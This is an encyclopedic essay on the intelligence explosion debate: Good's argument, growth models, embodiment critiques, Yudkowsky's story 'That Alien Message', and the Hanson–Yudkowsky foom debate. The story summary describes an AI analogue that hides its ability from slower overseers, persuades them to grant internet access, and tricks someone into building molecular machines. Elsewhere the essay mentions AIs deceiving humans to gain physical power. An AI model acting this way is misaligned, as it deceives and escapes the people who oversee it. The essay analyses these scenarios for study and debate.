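# Embodiment, engineering practice and the dispute over rapid AI capability gain

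## What is disputed, and who disputes it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over designing better AI systems, each generation speeds up the next, and machine ability soon far exceeds human ability. If this can happen, a laboratory might go within months or less from having a machine about as capable as a person to having one that nobody can control. The machine might then find ways to act on the physical world before anyone could respond.

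Many roboticists, engineers and philosophers doubt that chain of events. In their experience, ability comes from bodies, tools, experiments and slow practical work, and a computer that reasons better does not speed those up much. They add that anyone who forecasts an explosion should provide the evidence for it. Both sides use "takeoff" for the period between human-level AI and AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years to decades.

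### Good's argument

The argument in its usual form comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Many who repeat the line leave out its closing condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge kept the condition when he quoted Good in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993, reproduced by The Decoder),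 but he objected that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before the year 2000. He was wrong about the date, which says something about forecasts in this field and little about the mechanism. (His guess that the machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry has aged a good deal better.)

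The mechanism also has a gap. An ultraintelligent machine is by definition better than people at designing machines, but the definition doesn't settle how much better its successor will be or how long the successor will take to build. Suppose the second machine is 10 per cent better than the first, the third 5 per cent better than the second, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. The improvements never stop, but no machine is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. The philosopher David Chalmers named the premise that rules this out the proportionality thesis, and Good took something like it for granted. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Chalmers's version, which is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

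Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to build a case for AI risk on Good's idea, later recast the gap as a question about investment. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he asked about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking ability results when a system applies its existing ability to making better minds.

He also changed his vocabulary. In 1998 he had coined "seed AI" for a program built to understand and rewrite itself, starting a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that makes the next AI systems better. By the time of MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he preferred to ask about "capability gain", meaning how the power of a thinking system grows as people, or the system itself, add resources and design effort. Recursive self-improvement became one input among several. His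 example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go. Although nothing in it resembled a seed AI, it started from scratch and reached a level far above human play after three days of games against itself.

The wider claim that AI capability could rise quickly is harder to dismiss. Showing that programs cannot usefully rewrite themselves refutes seed AI, but larger computers and better training methods could still produce a fast rise. The wider claim is also harder to define. The philosopher David Thorstad complains, on the podcast page Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, that defenders of the explosion retreat to weaker versions when challenged.

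### Four claims under one name

A good deal of the quarrel comes from running four claims together:

1. AI can reach human level.
2. Once there, it can improve quickly.
3. It can do this without a body, as software in a data centre.
4. Its ability turns quickly into power over the physical world.

Someone can accept the claim about human-level AI and reject all the others, or accept every claim except the one about physical power. Evidence for one claim often gives little support to the next.

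Few people in the industry now dispute that human-level AI is possible. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat the idea as one that stopped being far-fetched speculation over the past decade. The cognitive scientist Mark Bishop disagrees. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, he argues that no computation can produce consciousness, understanding or mathematical insight, and that a person working with an AI will therefore always be more powerful than the AI alone. He acknowledges that philosophers have contested each of his three arguments for decades. Even if the arguments are sound, they may not show much about what AI can do, since a program could lack understanding in Bishop's sense and still design a better chip.

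The term "slow takeoff" can mislead. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a definition in 2018 that many have since used: takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be faster than any economic growth on record. Robin Hanson, an economist who has argued against Yudkowsky's version of events for years, wrote in 2008 that the arrival of machine intelligence could cut the world economy's doubling time from about 15 years to between a week and a month. The two sides can therefore both expect upheaval while disagreeing sharply about how AI will advance.

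Whether AI improvement requires physical work depends on which feedback loop drives it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, distinguishes three loops: better software, better chip designs and technology, and more chip factories. The software loop has the shortest delays because each round ends with training a new model. The chip production loop has the longest because each round requires building and equipping factories. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone could in principle run on existing computers, without waiting for new factories.

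Physical power raises the problem of factories again, along with everything else that people do by hand. Critics rely on two ideas here, bottlenecks and tacit knowledge. A bottleneck is a necessary step that nobody can speed up as much as the others, so it limits the whole project. If a project takes ten months of thinking and ten months of laboratory work, infinitely fast thinking only halves the total. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people have but cannot fully write down, such as a technician's feel for an unreliable machine, and an AI that learns from documents may never encounter it. People who expect a fast transition usually answer that software can hire, persuade or deceive humans who already have hands and skills, and that a much better thinker would need fewer experiments. The question of how many fewer has come up in nearly every debate between the two sides.

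### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Arguments about how fast AI will improve are often about the shape of a curve. If some measure of AI ability is 1 today and will be 2 in two years, three simple rules fit those two points.

Under linear growth the quantity gains the same amount in each period, here 1 every two years, and it reaches 11 after twenty years. Under exponential growth it multiplies by the same factor in each period. A quantity that doubles every two years doubles ten times in twenty years and grows about a thousandfold ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$). Under hyperbolic growth the doubling time shrinks. If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the tenth ends about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year.

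| Years from now | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |
| 20 | 11 | 1,024 | – |

The equation $\dot A = kA^r$, where $A$ is ability and $\dot A$ is its rate of growth, covers all three cases. Growth is linear when $r = 0$, exponential when $r = 1$, and hyperbolic when $r > 1$. The last column of the table shows $\dot A = A^2/4$, whose solution $A = 4/(4-t)$ goes to infinity at $t = 4$. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and futurists borrowed the word.

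Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, proposed the series of shrinking doublings in 1985. In his model, AI researchers run on computers and work to make computers faster, so each doubling of computer speed doubles the researchers' speed and halves the time to the next doubling. Ord (2026) retells the model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and doubts that anyone in the field expects computer speed to become infinite, as the model implies. The claim is only that growth might follow a hyperbola for a while, perhaps across many orders of magnitude, before some limit slows it.

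Ord also found a condition that bears directly on the critics' case and concerns what he calls the generation time, the time each round of improvement takes to design, build and train the next system. If that time never falls below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so there can be no singularity, however large the gain per round. A singularity needs rounds whose lengths add up to a finite total, as $2 + 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots = 4$ does, and gains that add up without limit. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can shrink arbitrarily close to zero. Any physical step in the loop, such as making a chip, helps to set the minimum.

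A fixed generation time does not ensure that growth is slow. Growth can still outpace every exponential, and in Ord's models it does so whenever the gains rise more than proportionally with ability. Even exponential growth can be alarmingly fast. If each generation took a month and brought a tenfold gain, ten months would bring a gain of ten billion times.

There is also no agreement on what $A$ measures. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating of players. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, so the same programs have improved exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord concludes that it is unclear which description is right. Whether a chart of AI progress looks straight or explosive may therefore depend on the units.

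### The case for bodies and surroundings

The critics draw on a tradition almost as old as the computer. Its central idea, embodiment, is that a mind learns and thinks partly through a body that senses and moves. A broader version, situated intelligence, is the idea that ability belongs to a mind together with its body, tools, culture and surroundings.

Alan Turing considered the idea in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*. As Brooks recounts in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Turing thought the sure way to make an intelligent machine was to replace every part of a man with machinery. The machine should "be allowed to roam the countryside" to find things out for itself, even though this would seriously endanger ordinary citizens. He judged the project too hard for the technology of the day. In 1951, Turing also wrote an early version of the opposing side's argument. *AI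 Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas, quotes his remark that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers".

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used embodiment to attack the AI of his time. Programmers in the 1960s wrote down facts and rules and had computers manipulate them as symbols. Dreyfus argued, most fully in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), that human skill does not work this way. A person crossing a crowded room does not consult a list of rules. They rely on their body and a sense of what matters in the situation, and he thought no list could replace these. He also accused the field of what Bishop, citing him, calls the first step fallacy, which is to assume that early progress will lead to the goal if continued, as if a monkey could reach the moon by climbing trees.

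A puzzle from robotics seemed to support him. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in the 1980s that computers found it fairly easy to match adults at intelligence tests or draughts but very hard to match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. He explained this puzzle, now called Moravec's paradox, by arguing that perception and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years and abstract reasoning over very little time, so the skills that feel effortless are the highly refined ones. Moravec belongs in the history of both camps, because he did not take the paradox as a reason to expect permanently slow progress and later refined Solomonoff's model of runaway growth.

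Rodney Brooks built robots based on the embodied view. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s, he abandoned the detailed internal map that earlier robots consulted before each move. His machines, some of them six-legged and insect-like, linked sensors to motors through layers of simple behaviours, and they handled cluttered surroundings by looking at them again. In 1992 his group began work on Cog, a humanoid robot.

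Large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, have since weakened the case for the strong form of the embodied thesis. Researchers had expected fluent language to require grounding in experience of the world, and Brooks concedes that these models became fluent without it, which surprised him. He now bases his argument on hands and touch, where text helps much less.

### The rationalist community, and why speed matters to it

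The other camp, the rationalist community, grew up largely online. It is a loose group of writers and researchers around the blog Overcoming Bias, where Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote, the forum LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he helped to start. Its members try to reason explicitly about probabilities, and many consider AI the largest risk humanity faces. They disagree about how quickly AI will gain capabilities, and Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over this at book length.

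Speed matters to the risk argument because it leaves people less time to notice and correct mistakes. Ord argues that rapid self-improvement would probably speed up AI abilities more than it would speed up safety research or public deliberation. He adds that it would make the jumps between models bigger, so society might never see the moderately dangerous systems whose failures it could learn from. A single AI with bad aims could also corrupt all its successors, and a developer a few months ahead of its rivals could gain a lead that nobody can close. In reply to much of the worry about AI, the AI researcher Rohin Shah has argued that if growth is slow, AI systems will probably fail in survivable ways before they fail in fatal ones, and people will learn from the failures. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey written against the sceptics, answers that a takeoff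 of ten or twenty years is still short in practical terms.

Doubt about fast growth and doubt about AI risk are separate positions. Bishop rejects the singularity but still sees an existential danger in autonomous machines, because he expects stupid ones to escalate one another's errors. He gives the mild example of two pricing programs that raised the price of a book about flies to more than $23 million on Amazon in 2011, and the serious one of two robot armies facing each other across the Korean border. Ord wrote *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival, but according to Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2026, he thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion.

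The burden of proof also depends on what the claim is for. Someone who asks others to believe that an intelligence explosion will happen has to show that it is more likely than not, but someone who asks for precautions may need to show only a modest chance of one, provided the possible loss is great and the precautions require fairly little sacrifice. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy compare waiting for certainty to buying a fire extinguisher once the house is burning. The comparison is a fair argument for precautions that require little sacrifice, but a weaker one for a halt to AI research, which would require much more.

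## Learning physics from a few images: "That Alien Message"

Slow experiments would hardly delay a much better thinker if it could work out the laws of nature from a few observations. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that a few might be enough.

### The story

On the story's Earth, the average IQ is 140 by today's scale, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars across the galaxy begin to change brightness. One star changes each second, becoming brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. The changes look evenly spaced only from Earth. People take them for a stream of bits, and most of the planet's best minds start working on it.

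The decoders find structure from statistics alone. The bits fall into groups of 32, and neighbouring groups differ in only about 7 bits. The stream roughly repeats after 512 groups, as a picture sent row by row would. The stars stop after about six weeks, leaving a grid of 512 by 256 groups, or 4,194,304 bits. After years of work, the decoders have two leading theories, that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space or that it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change by fixed local rules. To guard against theories that merely fit the data, they show bright students the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224.

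Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits favour the five-dimensional theory. Some of the objects have moved slightly, so physicists can propose laws of motion. They have to make major revisions when a third grid provides information about acceleration. The fourth adds little, and the next three look much as the physicists expect. The grids are in effect frames of a film from outside the universe, and the people decoding them conclude that their universe is a simulation on the senders' computer.

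Millennia later the senders start trying to teach the word for "rock", and people realise that the senders are not very bright. The humans hide their ability, wait a million years for instructions on how to reply, and talk the senders into giving them internet access. Then they read the senders' physics papers, work out how to design molecular machines, and trick someone into mixing the ingredients. By then half a billion years have passed for the humans, but only three days for the senders. The humans stand for an AI and the senders for the people who built it.

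By those figures, the decoders have about 60 billion times as long to think as the senders do. But thinking faster is a different advantage from learning from less data, and no amount of thinking time adds information to a grid. Even with that much time, the decoders don't fully know the senders' physics until they read the results of the senders' experiments.

### The claim and its hedges

Yudkowsky then claims that a "Bayesian superintelligence", a mind far beyond the human level that revises its probabilities correctly with every piece of evidence, would invent general relativity by the third webcam frame of a falling apple. General relativity is Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. The superintelligence would invent it only "as a hypothesis", and "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", since Newton's mechanics might rank above it, but the theory would be "under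 direct consideration". The superintelligence "might guess it from the first frame" if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

These hedges make the claim hard to test. Yudkowsky's standard for ideal reasoning is Solomonoff induction, devised by Ray Solomonoff, who also modelled ever-shorter doublings of computer speed. The method considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives more weight to shorter programs. Nobody can run it, because it needs infinite computing power. But a reasoner that could run it would have general relativity among its hypotheses, at least in computable form, before the first frame arrived. The claim therefore depends on how much weight the theory gets, which "direct consideration" doesn't specify.

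### How much a few bits can do

A string of $n$ bits can take $2^n$ values, so it can distinguish at most $2^n$ hypotheses. Thirty bits could in principle pick out one hypothesis from a billion. Yudkowsky accepts this limit and states it in terms of probability, saying that one more bit cannot, on average, rule out more than half of the probability that remains. He objects that when people hear that a quantity has a bound, they assume the bound lies near what they are used to. He gives the example of a supernova, whose power is bounded but far too great for a flame-retardant jumpsuit to protect against.

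The arithmetic supports Yudkowsky, and people plainly use far less of their data than they could. A single grid from the story could in principle separate $2^{4{,}194{,}304}$ hypotheses, a number more than a million digits long. Repetition in the grid lowers the figure a great deal, but it would still far exceed the number of theories that human physicists have drawn up.

However, a bit is fully informative only when the remaining hypotheses disagree about its value. A computational physicist writing as titotal, who published a long reply to the story in 2023, gives the example of a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on, which records an enormous number of pixels but reveals almost nothing. The first few frames of a falling apple would teach a new mind a great deal, perhaps including that objects exist in three dimensions and that they accelerate, but a twenty-first frame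 would add very little to the first twenty.

Einstein's work on gravity shows how little new data a new theory may need. Zahavy (2026) recounts in *LLMs can't jump* that Newton's law of gravity fitted almost everything when Einstein began looking for a replacement in 1907. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet. Einstein started instead from the thought that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity, and he spent the next eight years turning it into equations. He was on the wrong track for two of those years, because in 1913 he and a colleague found nearly the right mathematics and rejected it by mistake. A faster and more careful mind could have saved much of that time without any new measurements.

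Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, is closer to the embodied view. He thinks today's language models could probably derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions but could not have come up with them, because Einstein got them by imagining how it would feel to fall. He proposes giving AI a simulated world in which it can act, for instance by cutting the cable of a lift. The paper relies on one historical case and reports no experiment, so it is weaker evidence about language models than about Einstein.

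### What the decoders already knew

Einstein needed few new observations partly because he already had so many, and the same is true of the decoders. A commenter under *That Alien Message* objected that people can make sense of a thin signal because they have received rich ones since birth, and that a mind with nothing except the signal would go mad. Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this, arguing that mathematicians would have invented calculus without ever seeing a billiard ball accelerate and noting that Riemann worked out curved geometry before Einstein had any use for it. His answer is good for mathematics itself but weaker on which mathematics describes a real world, since people learned that from experience.

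In 2009, LessWrong contributors debated how much learning physics from data depends on prior knowledge. Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson at Cornell University had built a program that took measurements of moving objects, such as pendulums, and found quantities that stay constant, such as energy. One contributor offered it as a proof of concept for Yudkowsky's claim. Another, Silas Barta, replied that the builders had done most of the thinking. They had reduced the scene to a few positions and velocities, picked heavy parts so that air resistance barely mattered, and told the program to look for constant quantities. Barta compared this to giving a machine 89 of the 90 bits of the right hypothesis, which narrows $2^{90}$ candidates to two, and being surprised when it finds the last bit.

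Yudkowsky agreed with Barta that the program did not support his claim, and called it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". The contributor who had proposed it pointed out that a person would need years to find the same quantities by hand from the raw numbers. This point about speed is reasonable, but the claim was about needing less data.

The best-known AI systems in science have since come to resemble the story even less. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) observe that early programs of the Schmidt and Lipson type produced equations, whereas GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather forecaster, predicts extremely well without producing any. GraphCast also learned from a massive amount of past weather data rather than from three frames. Their table of discoveries has a question mark in the entry for new mathematical frameworks found by AI.

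An AI that had read the internet would already have Riemann's geometry, Einstein's papers and the results of several centuries of experiments. The objection about prior knowledge therefore weakens the webcam claim more than it weakens the worry that the claim illustrates. titotal concedes that no real AI would have as little data as the one in the example.

### Different laws, the same frames

Thinking longer cannot distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same observations. titotal imagines a webcam film of two apples falling side by side. They speed up at the same rate and do not drift together. Newton's law implies that they attract each other, but the force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. In ten seconds the attraction would move each apple about a nanometre. titotal's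 own figure is roughly a tenth of that, but the error does not affect the argument. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out moving air.

To a viewer who has never heard of the Earth, the film is consistent with many physical laws. The ground might pull equally on everything, objects might accelerate by nature, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. The idea that masses attract one another requires an unseen body roughly $10^{25}$ times as heavy as an apple, so a reasoner that prefers simple explanations would rank it low. titotal also reveals that the apple and grass pictured in the reply were computer graphics, made with two programs that contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

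This argument is less decisive against Yudkowsky's actual wording than it looks. titotal takes the claim to mean that the AI would give general relativity a fairly high probability, but Yudkowsky wrote only that the AI would have it under consideration. The spaceship even helps Yudkowsky's case a little, because Einstein built general relativity on the principle that nobody in a small closed room can tell gravity from steady acceleration. A mind that noticed this ambiguity would have one of Einstein's starting points. It would still lack another, the constant speed of light, which physicists learned from electromagnetism and which a film of an apple doesn't show.

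Physicists needed measurements from particular places to choose between Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity. General relativity accounts for the extra drift in Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds a century, and predicts that starlight passing near the Sun bends twice as much as in a Newtonian estimate. Astronomers checked the bending during the solar eclipse of 1919. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), by a theoretical physicist who has helped train AI models, makes the same point about the search for a quantum theory of gravity. Physicists already have elaborate candidates, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but lack the experimental evidence to choose among them.

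AI has now helped to write another candidate. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes an 83-page preprint that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published in November 2026 after extensive work with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. He claims that his theory gives finite answers where such calculations usually give infinities, and that it reproduces Einstein's equations at low energies. Some other physicists were unimpressed, and Peter Woit called it a "publicity stunt". Even if the mathematics is sound, agreement with Einstein at low energies can't show that the theory is true, because any serious rival has to agree there too.

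### Finding out which variable is the cause

A small calculation shows what an experiment adds. X and Y are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they agree 80 per cent of the time. X might cause Y, in which case X is set like a fair coin toss and Y then takes the same value with probability 0.8. Or Y might cause X in the same way. Observation alone can't distinguish these cases, because X and Y match 80 per cent of the time in both.

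Now suppose the observer sets X by hand. If X causes Y, Y will still match X 80 per cent of the time. If Y causes X, setting X does not affect Y, and the two will match only half the time.

| What the observer sees | Chance if X causes Y | Chance if Y causes X | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching: X and Y agree | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Watching: X and Y differ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Setting X: Y agrees | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
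| Setting X: Y differs | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The likelihood ratio in the last column is the chance of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its chance under the other. Each observation multiplies the odds between the hypotheses by that ratio. Watching multiplies them by 1, so a billion passive observations leave the odds exactly where they were. If X really does cause Y, each trial in which the observer sets X yields on average

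$$0.8\log_2 1.6 + 0.2\log_2 0.4 \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}.$$

Odds of 1,000 to 1 correspond to about 10 bits. Starting from even odds, the observer therefore needs about 36 trials.

A cleverer observer could need fewer trials by designing a cleaner experiment. If better equipment removed most of the noise, so that X and Y agreed 99 per cent of the time, about 11 trials would be enough. But even the cleverest observer would need some trials, and thinking faster wouldn't shorten them. If one trial takes a day and only one can run at a time, 36 trials take 36 days.

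The example favors the critics because its perfect symmetry gives a passive observer no way to tell which variable causes the other. Real films often show which event came first, and a gust of wind that bends the grass acts as a natural experiment. Other patterns of noise can also reveal the direction of causation. But the example leaves out the possibility that a third factor causes both X and Y. Setting X would not distinguish that case from Y causing X, so the observer would have to set Y as well.

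Some trials take much longer than others. *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, in The News International, reports that Anthropic's model Claude controls the laser pulses that researchers at Yale University fire at a rubidium atom, and does a week of human work in one night. An atom responds to a laser pulse almost at once, so most of that week was presumably human labour, which software can remove. Software would save much less of the time in a trial that has to wait for a crop to grow or a planet to move.

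### Tests on existing systems

No Bayesian superintelligence exists to test the webcam claim, but current models give some idea of what AI can infer and from how much data. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading expert most of a day, at an average cost of less than $3 each. The problems called for known methods, according to the Russian news report *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026). The one it missed involved finding the differential equation behind a given curve, which is a small version of inferring a law from observations. It may be a coincidence that the model missed a problem of this kind, since the wording was also ambiguous.

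In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a closer test: train an AI on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (El País, *El test de Einstein*, 2026). Berecki's *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina* reports that an attempt called Machina Mirabilis gave an AI only what people knew at the start of the twentieth century, and that the AI discovered neither relativity nor quantum physics. One failure is weak evidence about later systems. Success would not establish Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence would need hardly any data, because the AI would have matched Einstein using roughly the data he had.

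*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes a test closer to the story, in which AI agents had to discover laws that nobody has written down. ARIA's researchers invented five virtual worlds, each with about five rules unlike those on Earth, and let the agents run experiments there for up to 24 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two of those, but it found every relation in a world built to test causal reasoning. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither model found more than three of the five rules. ARIA counted the best of three runs and did not penalise wrong rules, so these scores are generous. They still show that AI agents can learn unfamiliar laws when they can intervene. ARIA also found that newer models did much better than those from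 six months earlier.

### Who owes a demonstration

Yudkowsky asks why anyone thinks the necessary amount of data is large. He argues that the known laws of physics are short, that human reasoning is wasteful, and that a theoretical limit far above human performance gives no reason to expect a superintelligence to stop near the human level. He later made a similar point to the AI researcher François Chollet, that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot. His argument means that anyone who says AI must learn at the human pace has to explain why, though it doesn't show that three frames are enough.

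Critics want a demonstration. In the comments under *That Alien Message*, Will Pearson suggested giving an approximation of the ideal reasoner a picture of bent grass, or three frames of a ball, to see whether it would derive general relativity. Yudkowsky answered that if anyone had an AI capable of this, its builders had either already made it safe or doomed everyone. "That's some expensive experimental evidence, there," he wrote. Pearson replied that he was asking only to see how much a limited version could do, not for a full AI.

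Pearson's request was reasonable, and a small test would be safe. Researchers could show a program short films of simple simulated worlds without revealing their laws, and count how many frames it needed before it could predict the rest. They could show people the same films for comparison. ARIA already counts each experiment against its agents in a separate task, finding a good recipe for a material from 40 compounds. Counting each observation against the agents while they look for laws would give Yudkowsky and his critics a number to debate.

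## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on sudden capability gain

A mind that could learn physics from a few frames would be an urgent danger only if ordinary software could quickly become such a mind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts, written mainly in late 2008, in which the two men disagree about whether it could. They use "foom" to mean a sudden, runaway rise in an AI's ability. Their underlying disagreement is about whether engineering progress comes from a few deep ideas or a great many small ones.

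In chapter 6, "Setting the Stage", Hanson listed many points on which he and Yudkowsky agreed, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented. Their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. The gap is smaller than it sounds, because evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11 would move a person from 1 per cent (odds of 1 to 99) to 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9).

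Yudkowsky spelled out his claim in chapter 33, "Recursive Self-Improvement". The rise would take weeks or hours, and it would be local, meaning that one system would leave everything else behind. He observed that most critics objected to the speed, whereas Hanson objected to the locality. (Hanson found the speed hard to swallow too, as he wrote in chapter 29.)

### Many small innovations

Hanson opened in chapter 1, "Fund UberTool?", with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, which owns a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

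The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the subject of chapters 2 and 3. Engelbart argued in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had the right idea early, a skilled team, and tools that the team used to build better tools. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he could have visited the future and seen modern software, because tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

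A project can get far ahead only if its rivals can't copy it. In chapter 4, "Friendliness Factors", Hanson listed conditions that affect the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap is wider when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and narrower when competitors share standards and learn from one another's work. He thought that farming and industry had left winners less far ahead of their rivals than the origin of life had, because information had come to spread more easily between competitors, and he took that as a good sign for AI.

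Chapter 32, a post from 2010, makes the same case by parody. One estimate put the value of land around New York in 2006 at $28 trillion. In the parody, anyone with a deep mathematical theory of cities could therefore build a better city, collect trillions and spend them on conquest. Hanson wrote that nobody fears this because cities work well mostly by getting lots of details right, and he thought minds were similar.

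Other critics pointed out that self-improving loops are already common. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on the chip maker Intel, which designs its next chips on computers containing its latest ones. Despite this loop, Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger. Vinding adds that even a million times as many programmers would soon run into other bottlenecks, such as hardware production and energy.

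Hanson later applied the argument about detail to intelligence in an essay called "Irreducible Detail". LessWrong readers discussed it in *Steelmaning AI risk critiques*, a thread collecting the best arguments against AI risk, and one of them recommended it as Hanson's best article against foom. On their account, Hanson saw a mind as a collection of many specialised parts, and AI progress as many mostly independent advances. One reader accepted the point about advances but objected that the brain's specialised parts "develop via a very general universal learning system". Another argued that a human-level AI must be able to make new parts for itself, and so could probably make a better version of itself. How fast it could do so would, in this reader's view, still be an open question.

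The objection about learning is strong, because if a single general procedure can produce the detail, a developer only has to find that procedure and then pay for data and computing power.

### Chimpanzees, people and fixed brains

The human brain was Yudkowsky's main evidence that a few design changes can matter enormously. Chapter 18, "Surprised by Brains", is a dialogue between two observers who see the first humans and have no idea what brains can do. The sceptic points out that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of human genes and concludes that they should be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas, which they plainly are not. According to chapter 33, the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times.

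Yudkowsky drew two conclusions from human evolution. The first, in chapter 35, "Hard Takeoff", is that general intelligence may have a threshold, so that a few final changes turn a limited mind into a far more powerful one. He called this "only a light suggestion", because several million years leave time for many changes. The second is that better minds were not getting much harder to find, at least up to the human level. Selection pressure on brains was roughly constant, and progress did not slow as they approached that level. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it.

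Hanson replied in the comments to chapter 38 that a fourfold difference in brain size is far too little to show this. He was right that size alone is weak evidence, since it measures how much tissue evolution added, not how hard the improvement was to find. On the threshold, he replied in the comments to chapter 18 that chimpanzees could not copy the human improvements. Genes rarely cross between species, whereas people copy each other's ideas all the time. Yudkowsky answered that no human could copy an improved brain algorithm from an AI either. That is a good reason to think an AI could outpace people, but it doesn't explain why the AI would outpace rival AIs, which is what Hanson had asked.

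The comparison also conflates the effects of brains with those of culture. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old and farming roughly 10,000, so people lived without farms or cities for about 97 per cent of that time. Vinding similarly argues that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, their cars would go no faster and their power stations would produce no more energy. This objection is weaker for an AI that starts with everything people have written down, though the AI would still have to use the existing power stations.

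Yudkowsky also drew on the brain to answer Hanson's figures on growth. Hanson saw four transitions in the record (animal brains, humans, farming and industry), each bringing faster growth, and he expected the next to resemble them. Yudkowsky objected in chapters 5 and 11 that human brains had stayed about the same throughout the growth of farming and industry. Science changed what people thought about but not how their brains were built. An AI that redesigns itself would change the intelligence that produces the growth, so past growth is a poor guide to what would follow. Yudkowsky wrote that if chip engineers thought a million times faster, he would be "downright indignant" to see chips improve more slowly.

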